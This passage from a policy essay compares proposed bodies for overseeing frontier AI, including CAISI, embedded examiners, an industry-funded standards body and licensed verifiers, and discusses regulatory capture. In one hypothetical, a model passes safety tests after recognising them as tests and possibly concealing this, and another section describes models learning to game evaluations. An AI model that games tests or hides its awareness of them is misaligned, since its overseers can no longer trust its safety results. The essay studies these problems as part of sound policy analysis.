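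At first, CAISI+ would still work mainly through voluntary agreements. The memo recommends that the White House study whether CAISI+ also needs legal powers, such as the right to test models or to demand documents after an incident, as US investigators can after a plane crash.

On 4 June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft Great American AI Act that would put CAISI into law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, the centre would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, could charge fees to large developers, and could pay experts more than the normal government scale allows. Large developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in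 imminent danger.

A law would make CAISI harder to close or redirect. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models. Under the draft law, though, the Commerce Secretary would still choose the director, so the centre could be independent of the companies and still face pressure from a Secretary who wants good news about them.

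### Examiners inside the companies

Large banks have government examiners who work in their offices. Two Wharton School professors want the same for frontier AI companies, according to *Experts Everywhere*, a post on A Plebe's Site that quotes their proposal in order to attack it. The professors argue that frontier AI companies, like banks, are too complex to govern through legislation alone and change too quickly for a single approval to be enough. Industry fees could fund the government supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day politics.

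An examiner who is at an AI company all year can notice things that a tester with a finished model would miss, such as that a safety team has lost half its staff or that the company has been using a model internally since March. She can also see material that the company could never safely publish. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, may see much of this too, but he is there by the company's invitation, which it can withdraw.

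Peter Conti-Brown, also at Wharton, describes bank supervision as a way for public and private actors to share the management of risk. The bank controls everyday risks, but the government can't give up control of the remaining risk, because it has in effect guaranteed that the financial system will survive. No government has made such a guarantee for AI, but the public would still bear the remaining risk, because no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

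The blogger objects that examiners sat inside the banks that failed in 2023 and didn't prevent the failures. These included the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets (Tarullo 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). This is a serious problem for the view that having examiners on site is enough. The blogger also objects that officials leak and that Chinese spies have repeatedly got into US government systems. This risk applies to any public body that handles model weights or information about security flaws. It is a reason to pay for the kind of secure facility the FAS memo describes, or to have examiners look at the most sensitive material only on the company's own computers.

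### A standards body that industry pays for

Hassabis published his own proposal on 14 July 2026. He wants the US to set up a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with the companies for staff. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

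It would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a score on them that makes a model "Frontier-class". It raises the bar as AI improves.
2. Companies with such models give them to the body up to 30 days before release. At first they do this voluntarily.
3. The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, tests the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
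4. Once the tests have proved effective, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US.
5. After release, companies work with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

Start-ups and universities without frontier models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the situation became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted it to start work within months, ideally before the end of the year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would prefer a federal agency that could block releases as soon as it started work.

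An advantage of making the tests voluntary at first is that they can begin before Congress acts and before anyone is sure that they work. But the body would then be weakest when it was least experienced. The 30 days also come at the end of a model's development, so a company could use a model for months to write code and help design its successor before the body saw it.

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by two former government AI advisers and a specialist in digital policy, treats FINRA as a reasonable starting point and then lists the questions Hassabis leaves open. FINRA has never had to handle findings that were national security secrets. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Allied governments might not accept an American body that American companies pay for, and the public might not trust one that ignores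 jobs and privacy. A certificate also describes a model only as it was on the day of the test, and developers keep changing their models.

The article proposes splitting the body into separately funded functions. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry money would fund testing equipment that every evaluator could use. Companies would then have less influence over the standard, although whoever builds the equipment would still have some influence over what it can measure.

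### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that governments lack the technical skill to turn their aims into detailed requirements quickly enough, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide which risks are worth taking. They first proposed a way to combine the two in 2019.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve that outcome, and AI companies must buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find better methods. For example, a private regulator for banks might build its own AI to sample transactions and check the banks' AI systems automatically. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would build such tools itself. The government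 still licenses the regulators and audits their results.

Obernolte and Trahan have adopted a version of this idea. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the House on 23 July as part of the successor to their draft, would create licensed independent verification organisations. These would assess "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their published safety plans.

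To get a licence, a verifier would have to show the Commerce Department that it was independent of the AI industry, explain its methods and how it would keep them up to date, and describe how it would get companies to fix problems. The department could consult expert panels. The department would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had ignored.

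That exception gives verifiers a good reason to report the weaknesses they find in a model's safeguards. A verifier that reports a weakness is protected, but it could lose its business if it keeps quiet and the weakness later matters. The exception might also encourage verifiers to report every conceivable weakness, as medicine leaflets list every side effect, and officials would then have to work out which ones matter.

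Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that it sets one public standard without fixing a testing method in law, and that officials could revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Revoking licences after failures makes sense for ordinary harms such as fraud, because officials can count fraudulent transactions, and a verifier that lets too many through will soon have a bad record. But even a bad verifier will usually have a clean record on catastrophes. If careless verification leaves a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year, the verifier has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Officials can't wait for outcomes, so they have to judge the verifier's methods. Private verifiers therefore reduce the number of experts a government needs, but it still needs some of its own to judge those methods.

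The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds for spending and computing power but not lower them. This is odd, because cheaper training methods would presumably let smaller companies build dangerous models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave the bill a mixed welcome in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, and called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*), and any bill that hasn't become law by then will have to start again.

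### A new federal agency

Some people think all these designs are too narrow. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare US technology policy to old software that programmers have patched for decades but never rewritten. For example, Congress never passed a comprehensive privacy law for companies, but it did pass a law about video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. Frontier AI companies train their models on data that such narrow laws barely cover, and they depend on cloud and search companies that Congress has left largely unregulated.

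Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with a much wider job. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, protect people's data and prepare for new technologies. They point out that FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities law and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. A FINRA for AI would have neither, so it would have to enforce standards that no legislature had passed.

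They also object to how the government has been regulating AI without such an agency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next one. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The government acted quickly, but outsiders could not tell what evidence it had acted on or what had changed before it relented.

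Fukuyama also suspects that AI needs its own regulator. When lorries became important in the early twentieth century, Congress put them under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which knew about railways. He considers that a mistake, because lorries and railways have very different economics. He adds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules in a statute, so Congress would have to decide how much discretion to give the regulator. He also worries that the government would outsource the expertise to private firms, as it often has before.

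Setting up such an agency would take time. Obernolte and Trahan split their much smaller package into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. An agency with authority over safety, competition and privacy would affect even more interests, and once created it would still have to hire staff. Meanwhile, states have been acting on their own. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon oversee private organisations that verify AI risks. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that one of these partial measures may be better than nothing.

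### Experts for everyone else

Most governments have no frontier AI company to inspect. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks for international help with this problem. Its 22 signatories are the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The statement remained open for others to join, and three weeks later Komaitis counted more than 30 countries.

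The signatories call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and evaluations they trust. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability. The original signatories don't include the United States or China, where the leading companies are. Without those two countries, an institution could evaluate the models that companies chose to show it, or that its members insisted on seeing before allowing them into their markets.

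The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research, which is useful to governments that can't interpret the research themselves. But the panel doesn't produce its own evidence, so where only companies have tested a model, it depends on what they publish.

Komaitis agrees with the demand for testing but has doubts about a single global institution. He prefers a network of national and regional institutes, with the internet as his example. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. A centre for handling such emergencies followed, but it didn't become a world authority. Other countries and industries set up their own teams, and in 1990 some of them formed an association to share what they learned.

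For AI, each institute would study how people use models in its own area. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language that nobody in Silicon Valley would think to test. The institutes would need common methods, so that their results could be compared, and accreditation, so that companies could trust them with controlled access. Komaitis admits that AI is much more concentrated than the internet was. This matters a great deal for his proposal because it limits what the institutes could examine. A network engineer in 1988 could examine the worm on her own machine, but an institute in Nairobi can examine the inside of a frontier model only if a company on another continent agrees or has published the weights. A network would also give more people access to secrets, so it seems better suited to testing released models than to guarding unreleased ones.

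### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Experts can estimate a risk, but that doesn't mean they should decide whether to take it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's risks would count as acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed them. A model might be expected to save 500 lives through medical research and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. On average, it would save 500 people and kill 100. Many people would still refuse to take that risk, and expertise in neural networks wouldn't show that they were wrong.

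In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies usually choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time to hear from experts, and ask them for a decision.

Landemore and Tang also argue that independent experts would help rivals trust each other. They compare the companies, and the US and China, to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Each would rather share the stag than have a hare to himself, but he will chase a hare if he thinks someone else is about to. The stag is a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. The hunters don't need a ruler to force them to cooperate if they can see that everyone is still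 in place. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have promised evaluators employee-like access to their companies, which would help. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by a company, using risk thresholds it has defined, can't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government.

An assembly would have a stronger claim to speak for the public than a board of engineers, but the Chinese and US governments might not trust it more. Assemblies also tend to take months, so they are better suited to questions such as how fast AI should advance than to urgent decisions such as whether a company may release a model within days. Members would rely on experts to explain the evidence, so they would need independent ones at least as much as ministers do.

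### The designs side by side

| Design | Who pays | Who appoints | Access to models | Who may publish | What power follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | Taxpayers | Commerce Department | Voluntary, one release at a time | CAISI, within its confidentiality agreements | Advice |
| Larger US centre | Congress, plus fees in the draft Act | Commerce Secretary in the draft Act | Models on its own secure computers in the FAS plan | The centre, in yearly reports to Congress in the FAS plan | Advice; licensing of verifiers in the draft Act |
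| Resident examiners | Industry fees | President and Senate for the leaders | Continuous, inside the company | Nobody, for most of what they see | Findings and orders, if Congress copies bank supervision |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Mostly industry | Left open | Up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first | Left open | Later, a model must pass before US release |
| Licensed verifiers | The developers they check | Developers choose from a licensed list | Enough company material to do the audit | Developers publish safety plans; verifiers report to government | Required fixes; loss of the verifier's licence |
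| Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency | Congress would decide | Usually the president and Senate | Whatever the law requires | Whatever the law requires | Enforcement of federal rules |
| Stubb and Støre's institution | Left open | Left open to UN members | Sufficient access for qualified evaluators | Governments share incident reports | Standards and meetings of states |
| UN scientific panel | Funding through the UN | General Assembly | Existing research | The panel | Advice |
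| Komaitis's network | Each institute's own backers | Each institute | Controlled access after accreditation | Institutes share methods and findings | Evidence for governments |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | Independent of companies and governments | Members represent humanity's diversity | Through technical evaluators | The assembly | A judgement that rivals might trust |

### When an examiner doubts a clean result

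A company's new model passes all 200 of its safety tests. Maria, an examiner, reads the model's written reasoning and finds comments in 30 tests that the situation looked artificial. The company sets those 30 aside and cites the other 170. Maria suspects that the model also recognised some of those as tests but didn't write it down.

Suppose an expert at Hassabis's Standards Body suspects that a model is good at spotting tests. She gets the model up to 30 days before release. She can run tests that the company has never seen, and make them look as much like ordinary work as possible. If the model fails, she has a result she can show to anyone, and once passing has become mandatory, the company can't release the model in the US. If it passes, she may still be suspicious, but the model has met the standard and the body has no way to count her suspicion against it. She could ask for more time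 to write a better test, but the company would probably resist.

If Maria is a resident examiner, she has been in the building since training began. She may remember that in March the engineers added hundreds of training examples that closely resembled the safety tests. She can ask for a version of the model from February and see whether it behaves differently. She can also talk to the engineers and look at the work the model has been doing for the company's own staff outside of testing. She can raise the alarm before the model fails a test.

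But then she has to persuade her superiors. The company will say that the model passed every test, and she will have an odd remark in 30 transcripts, a change in the training data and a bad feeling. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had much better evidence and still spent months seeking agreement. She also can't ask outside scientists whether she is right, because most of what she knows is confidential.

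Maria would do better inside the company than at the Standards Body unless she could turn her doubt into a test. As models get better at recognising tests, more examiners will have doubts that no test can settle. They will need to be inside the companies to investigate these doubts, and they will need superiors willing to act on an expert's judgement even when all the test results are good.

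## The view that oversight bodies will be captured or act for show

Maria, the examiner who doubted a clean test result, needed superiors who would act on her judgement. Sceptics expect such superiors to side with the company, or to file her report and change nothing. This could happen even if no one is corrupt, because a few companies hold most of the money, talent and information in frontier AI, and an overseer needs all three. The companies are also helping to design their overseers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight and then began planning their own body.

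### How an industry captures its regulator

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a regulator can do things they can't, such as keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities. It had not let a new major airline start since 1938. Airlines had much more reason to try to influence its decisions than passengers did. If high fares cost ten million passengers $5 each, the airlines have $50 million to share and a good reason to lobby, while no passenger will hire a lobbyist to save $5.

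Researchers now use "regulatory capture" more broadly. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Bad policy that officials devise without industry influence doesn't count, and neither does a company persuading officials not to make a mistake. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest was, and people disagree about that. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals.

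Capture can be material, informational or cultural. In material capture, officials are swayed by what they stand to gain or lose. An examiner who hopes to triple her salary next year by joining the company she examines may not want a reputation for being difficult. Informational capture happens when officials know only what the industry tells them. An honest regulator that has only the company's test results can still decide as the company would like. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's assumptions, perhaps because they admire its leaders. One expert told Wei and colleagues that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

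A remedy for one form of capture may not work against another. Banning officials from taking industry jobs doesn't help an official who has only the company's data, and more data won't help one who believes only people who build models can understand them.

### Checking for show

Performative oversight produces reports and reassurance without changing what companies build or release, and it can happen without any industry influence. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal rules because society expects them to, then keep those rules apart from their daily work because following them closely would get in the way. For example, a hospital might make every nurse take an online course on handwashing and tell journalists that 98% passed, but never check whether nurses wash their hands.

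In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that checking can become a ritual. Auditors rarely have the time or knowledge to check an organisation's work directly, so they check its internal controls instead. The organisation learns to produce the records they want, and people feel reassured. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits of smaller developers could become a ritual too, because a company could perfectly follow a useless safety plan.

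Capture and ineffectiveness are separate problems, and an oversight body can have one without the other. A captured aviation regulator might let airlines delay expensive repairs but still be partly effective, because it would ground aircraft with cracked wings, since airlines don't want crashes either. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post, recently tested other companies' AI models and warned that they might be restricting free expression. The board is independent of those companies, but they can ignore its report because it has no formal way to influence them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

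### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts. They contacted nobody who worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence over academia in 10, and control over what information gets out in 9. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were currently important.

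These experts worried more about informational capture than about payments. Companies set the agenda by, for example, telling politicians that regulation would let China win, or by shifting the debate to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared debating those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US AI policy. The counts come from only 17 interviews, so they show what some well-placed people had noticed, not which methods worked. There was also very little AI regulation to capture at the time. No expert thought companies were trying to shape the structure of the bodies that would oversee them, but that finding is now out of date because leading companies are planning such a body themselves.

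For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Twenty-five of the articles came from their group's own collection, and 75 from Reuters coverage of three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances, and the most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate and evasion of the law. The most common excuse, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

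These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people labelled each article separately. They agreed completely on only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The list also includes things that Wei and colleagues wouldn't call capture, such as a company ignoring copyright law, because breaking a rule doesn't involve controlling the people who write it.

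Birhane and colleagues say that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs, but they still want policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that companies use many methods and put a lot of their effort into public argument. The apparent focus on public argument may partly reflect what gets reported, because reporters can quote a public speech more easily than a conversation at a private dinner.

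### Safety research as a reason to wait

Some sceptics think that safety research can help companies avoid regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use this research to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They don't claim that the research is bad or that safety techniques fail.

AI companies have promised to add safeguards when tests show a model has reached a certain level of capability, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to support those promises. But when California considered a safety bill in 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the science of testing was too new for prescriptive laws. OpenAI had told the US government something similar in 2023 and urged it to help the science mature. Companies also fund some of the research meant to advance that science, which makes their voluntary promises look more scientific.

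If a company can rely on a test to decide when to add safeguards, a regulator should be able to rely on it too. The companies can reasonably reply that they can correct a badly designed promise in a week, while a badly designed law may last for decades. One can judge their sincerity by whether they ever decide that the science is ready. Amodei seems to have done so by June 2026, when he called for a federal agency with the power to block models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. That is evidence against the idea that leading companies always use safety research to delay binding rules, though such an agency might still depend on tests that the companies had paid to develop.

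### Tests that become targets

A regulator with honest staff and plenty of money can still end up acting for show. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure stops working once people know they are being judged by it. For example, programmers whose bosses count their lines of code write long, repetitive programs. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI makes this worse. Volkswagen's engineers had to understand the emissions test and design a way to cheat it, whereas a model can learn to do well on tests without anyone intending it to.

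Gasser and colleagues exaggerate when they write that models adapt while being evaluated, because a model's weights normally stay the same during a test. But developers alternate training with testing, so the tests can shape the model even if nobody trains on the questions. After enough rounds, a good score may not show how the model will perform outside the test.

Regulators could notice this by comparing safety scores with incidents after release. If a model's safety score rises from 60% to 99% in a year and serious incidents remain just as common, the test has probably stopped measuring safety. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in March 2026 that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it.

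Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives, regularly reviewing whether each test still tracks its intended risk, and giving every major test an expiry date. The expiry date is particularly useful because an outdated test would lapse by default, and anyone who wanted to keep it would have to show that it still worked. Someone independent and knowledgeable would still have to judge whether they had shown this.

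### When banks paid for their own ratings

The most common precedent for what could go wrong with licensed verifiers comes from finance. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans together and sold shares in the bundles to investors, who relied on credit-rating agencies to judge each bundle's risk. The bank chose and paid the agency. As Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the bank could go to a more obliging agency if an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the safest rating. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis.

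Choosing your own judge is a problem even if all the judges are honest. Suppose three agencies each mistakenly give a bad bundle AAA one time in five, independently of one another. A bank that has to accept the first opinion gets AAA for a bad bundle 20% of the time, but if it can ask all three and use the highest rating, that rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). The agencies that make the most mistakes in the banks' favour also get the most business.

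Scholl expects the same of private AI verifiers. A rating agency that refused a rating lost a customer immediately, while any punishment for a bad rating came years later and never threatened the firm's survival. He also thinks customers may put less pressure on AI verifiers to be strict. People who buy a building want it to meet a strict fire code because a fire would endanger them. Someone who buys an AI system may prefer a lenient verifier, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

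Governments may be reluctant to revoke a bad verifier's licence, though supporters of verifiers can cite that power as a safeguard. Scholl points out that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. AI verifiers may be scarce too. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a new pilot scheme in Connecticut allows at most five, so revoking one licence could remove a fifth of the market.

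### The regulator that brokers pay for

Hassabis modelled his Standards Body on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, which brokers must join and fund. *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (Tuch, 2015) collected every disciplinary case that FINRA brought between January 2008 and June 2013. FINRA sanctioned 4,116 people, but only 18 of them were investment bankers, who help companies to merge or sell shares. It sanctioned ten of the 18 for mistreating clients, and none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering, the most important deals they work on. It also sanctioned 1,645 firms, seven of them for their investment bankers' misconduct.

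Tuch doubts that investment bankers simply behave well, because Delaware judges, who hear many merger disputes, had repeatedly criticised them by then. In 2011 one judge wrote of bankers "secretly and selfishly" manipulating the sale of a company. Tuch checked the records of bankers these judges had criticised and found no disciplinary actions against them.

Capture is only one of several explanations Tuch considers. FINRA knew little about investment banking, had limited power to demand documents, prioritized ordinary investors, and mostly waited for clients to complain. Bankers also had very high status, which sounds like cultural capture, but the other problems could affect an uncaptured regulator too. Tuch would keep self-regulation, because it can set finer rules than the law can, and would add a specialist body that looked for misconduct without waiting for complaints. FINRA (2026)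 has since reviewed its enforcement and still thinks that industry expertise and feedback make self-regulation work. They probably do, but they also give the industry many chances to influence its regulator.

FINRA seems to have been much more active against ordinary brokers than against a powerful elite, and a standards body for frontier AI would oversee only an elite. It would also have fewer funders. FINRA can risk annoying any one of its thousands of member firms, but if five AI companies each paid a fifth of the AI body's budget, a threat from one of them would be serious. Hassabis wants independent experts to hold most of the board seats. This would help them win votes, but perhaps not overrule a company whose money pays their staff.

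### The charge that safety rules are the capture

Other critics fear that regulation will be too strict on everyone except the leading companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. He says that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect.

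This is close to what Stigler had in mind. Suppose complying with a safety rule costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but half for one that takes in $40 million. The larger company might happily accept the rule to drive the smaller one out of business. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested a cheaper version, in which large companies get the law to require what they already do, so only their competitors have to spend more.

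Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet succeeded commercially, so they weren't trying to protect their position. That is much less true now. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is still a good point. The current proposals also exempt small companies from their heaviest requirements.

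Even with an exemption, Gomez's worry about who writes the rules would remain. Hassabis told Axios that getting tested would be a mark of prestige, which suggests that customers might trust tested companies more than untested ones. The standards body would also have to decide when a growing company stopped being exempt, and its main funders would be that company's rivals.

A rule that hurts small companies isn't necessarily a sign of capture. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't take them back, so there is good reason to demand strong evidence of safety first, even though this would benefit companies that keep their weights private. A rule is more suspicious when it requires something that large companies happen to have, such as a safety team of 200 people, instead of something that reduces risk, such as strong protection against model theft. Those who allege capture have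 interests too. Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture.

The two kinds of critic are often political opponents, but both could be right about the same body if it is lenient with the companies that fund it and strict with everyone else.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

The obvious remedy is to stop companies from paying their overseers directly. A government could collect a compulsory fee from every large developer and pass the money on to the overseers, so that no company could withhold its share after a bad report. Donors could also fund oversight. AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent safety audits, gets money from foundations, wealthy individuals, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI says it has also received donations from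 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. These employees "know where the bodies are buried", according to its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to be OpenAI's policy chief.

Separate funding is a good remedy for material capture, but it doesn't address the other forms. An auditor paid by a foundation still has to get data from the company and may have spent years working there. Donors can also have their own agendas. Fathom, for example, promotes licensed verifiers, so it has a reason to want more auditing.

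Companies could also lose the right to choose their auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can help. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

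The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the random assignment contributed. Rechecking the auditors' work may have mattered a lot, and that would be harder to do with AI audits. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again to check whether the auditor lied, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether a model is deceptive.

Scholl has a different objection. Supporters of private verifiers want them to compete to invent better tests, but a verifier has little reason to do so if it gets the same number of clients however good its work is. A government could send more clients to the best verifiers, but it would need experts who could identify them.

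### Insurers with their own money at stake

The Institute for Law & AI would rather make developers buy liability insurance. A verifier that approves a dangerous model risks its licence, but it also loses customers if it is too strict. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay for the damage, so being strict can save it money. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million, and skipping a $2 million test makes a full payout one percentage point more likely. Skipping the test would cost the insurer $5 million on average, so it would insist on the test or charge more.

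This works only if the insurer knows what it is insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which AI models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to verify their customers' security well or make them reduce the risk.

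CSIS is mainly describing businesses that use AI, which far outnumber frontier developers. If the law required insurance, an insurer could deny coverage to a developer that refused to have its models inspected, and the developer would then have to allow inspection or stop work. So the access problem may be easier to solve for frontier companies. But the insurer would need the same scarce experts as everyone else.

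Insurance also does little about the largest risks because, as with fines, the possible loss is capped. The insurer in the example can't lose more than $500 million, however bad the disaster. It also has little experience from which to estimate how likely a very large disaster is. Insurance seems best suited to fraud, faulty advice and smaller cyberattacks, which are common enough for insurers to learn from.

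### Publishing findings and binding the company

An overseer that can publish its findings is harder to ignore. Just Security complains that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee did not stop the company from adding mental health features to its chatbot, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. Because the committee's decisions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it objected and lost or never objected. Yew and Judge note that the UK AI Security Institute, citing security and commercial secrecy, often doesn't disclose what its tests found or whether companies acted on the results.

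However, publishing a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help criminals, and once a test is published, companies soon start training their models to pass it. An overseer could avoid these problems by publishing its conclusions and the company's response immediately, and the tests only after it has stopped using them.

Meta's Oversight Board has had more practice at independent oversight than anyone in AI. In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the board's co-chairs recall that Facebook, as Meta was then called, had gone through a series of scandals over privacy, elections and human rights, and was deciding alone what billions of people could say on its platforms. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions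 about whether to remove or restore posts. The board has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them at least in part.

So a company can create a body with the power to overrule it and then follow that body's rulings. The 75% figure is harder to interpret, because it counts partial adoption and Meta could choose the recommendations that were easiest to adopt. Others have judged the board more harshly. The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* summarises a paper that calls the result a "tremendous missed opportunity".

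Yoshino and Lemos admit the board is far from perfect, but they think its structure would work for AI. They want a body with funding the company can't take back. Its members would come from all over the world, serve fixed terms, and lose their seats only for misconduct or a similar cause. The body would judge the company by standards the company couldn't change for its own convenience, publish its reasons, and require a public reply even to advice that wasn't binding.

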